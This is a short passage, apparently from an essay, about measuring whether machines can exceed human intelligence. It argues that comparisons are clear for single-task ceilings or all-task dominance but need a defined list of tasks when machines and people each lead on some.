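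Their objection doesn't affect ceilings on single tasks, since a perfect score in a chess ending is the same for any player. It also leaves room for some overall comparisons, because a system that did better than people at every task on a list would come out ahead however the tasks were weighted. But when a machine leads on some tasks and people lead on others, nobody can test the claim that human intelligence "can be exceeded" without a list of tasks.
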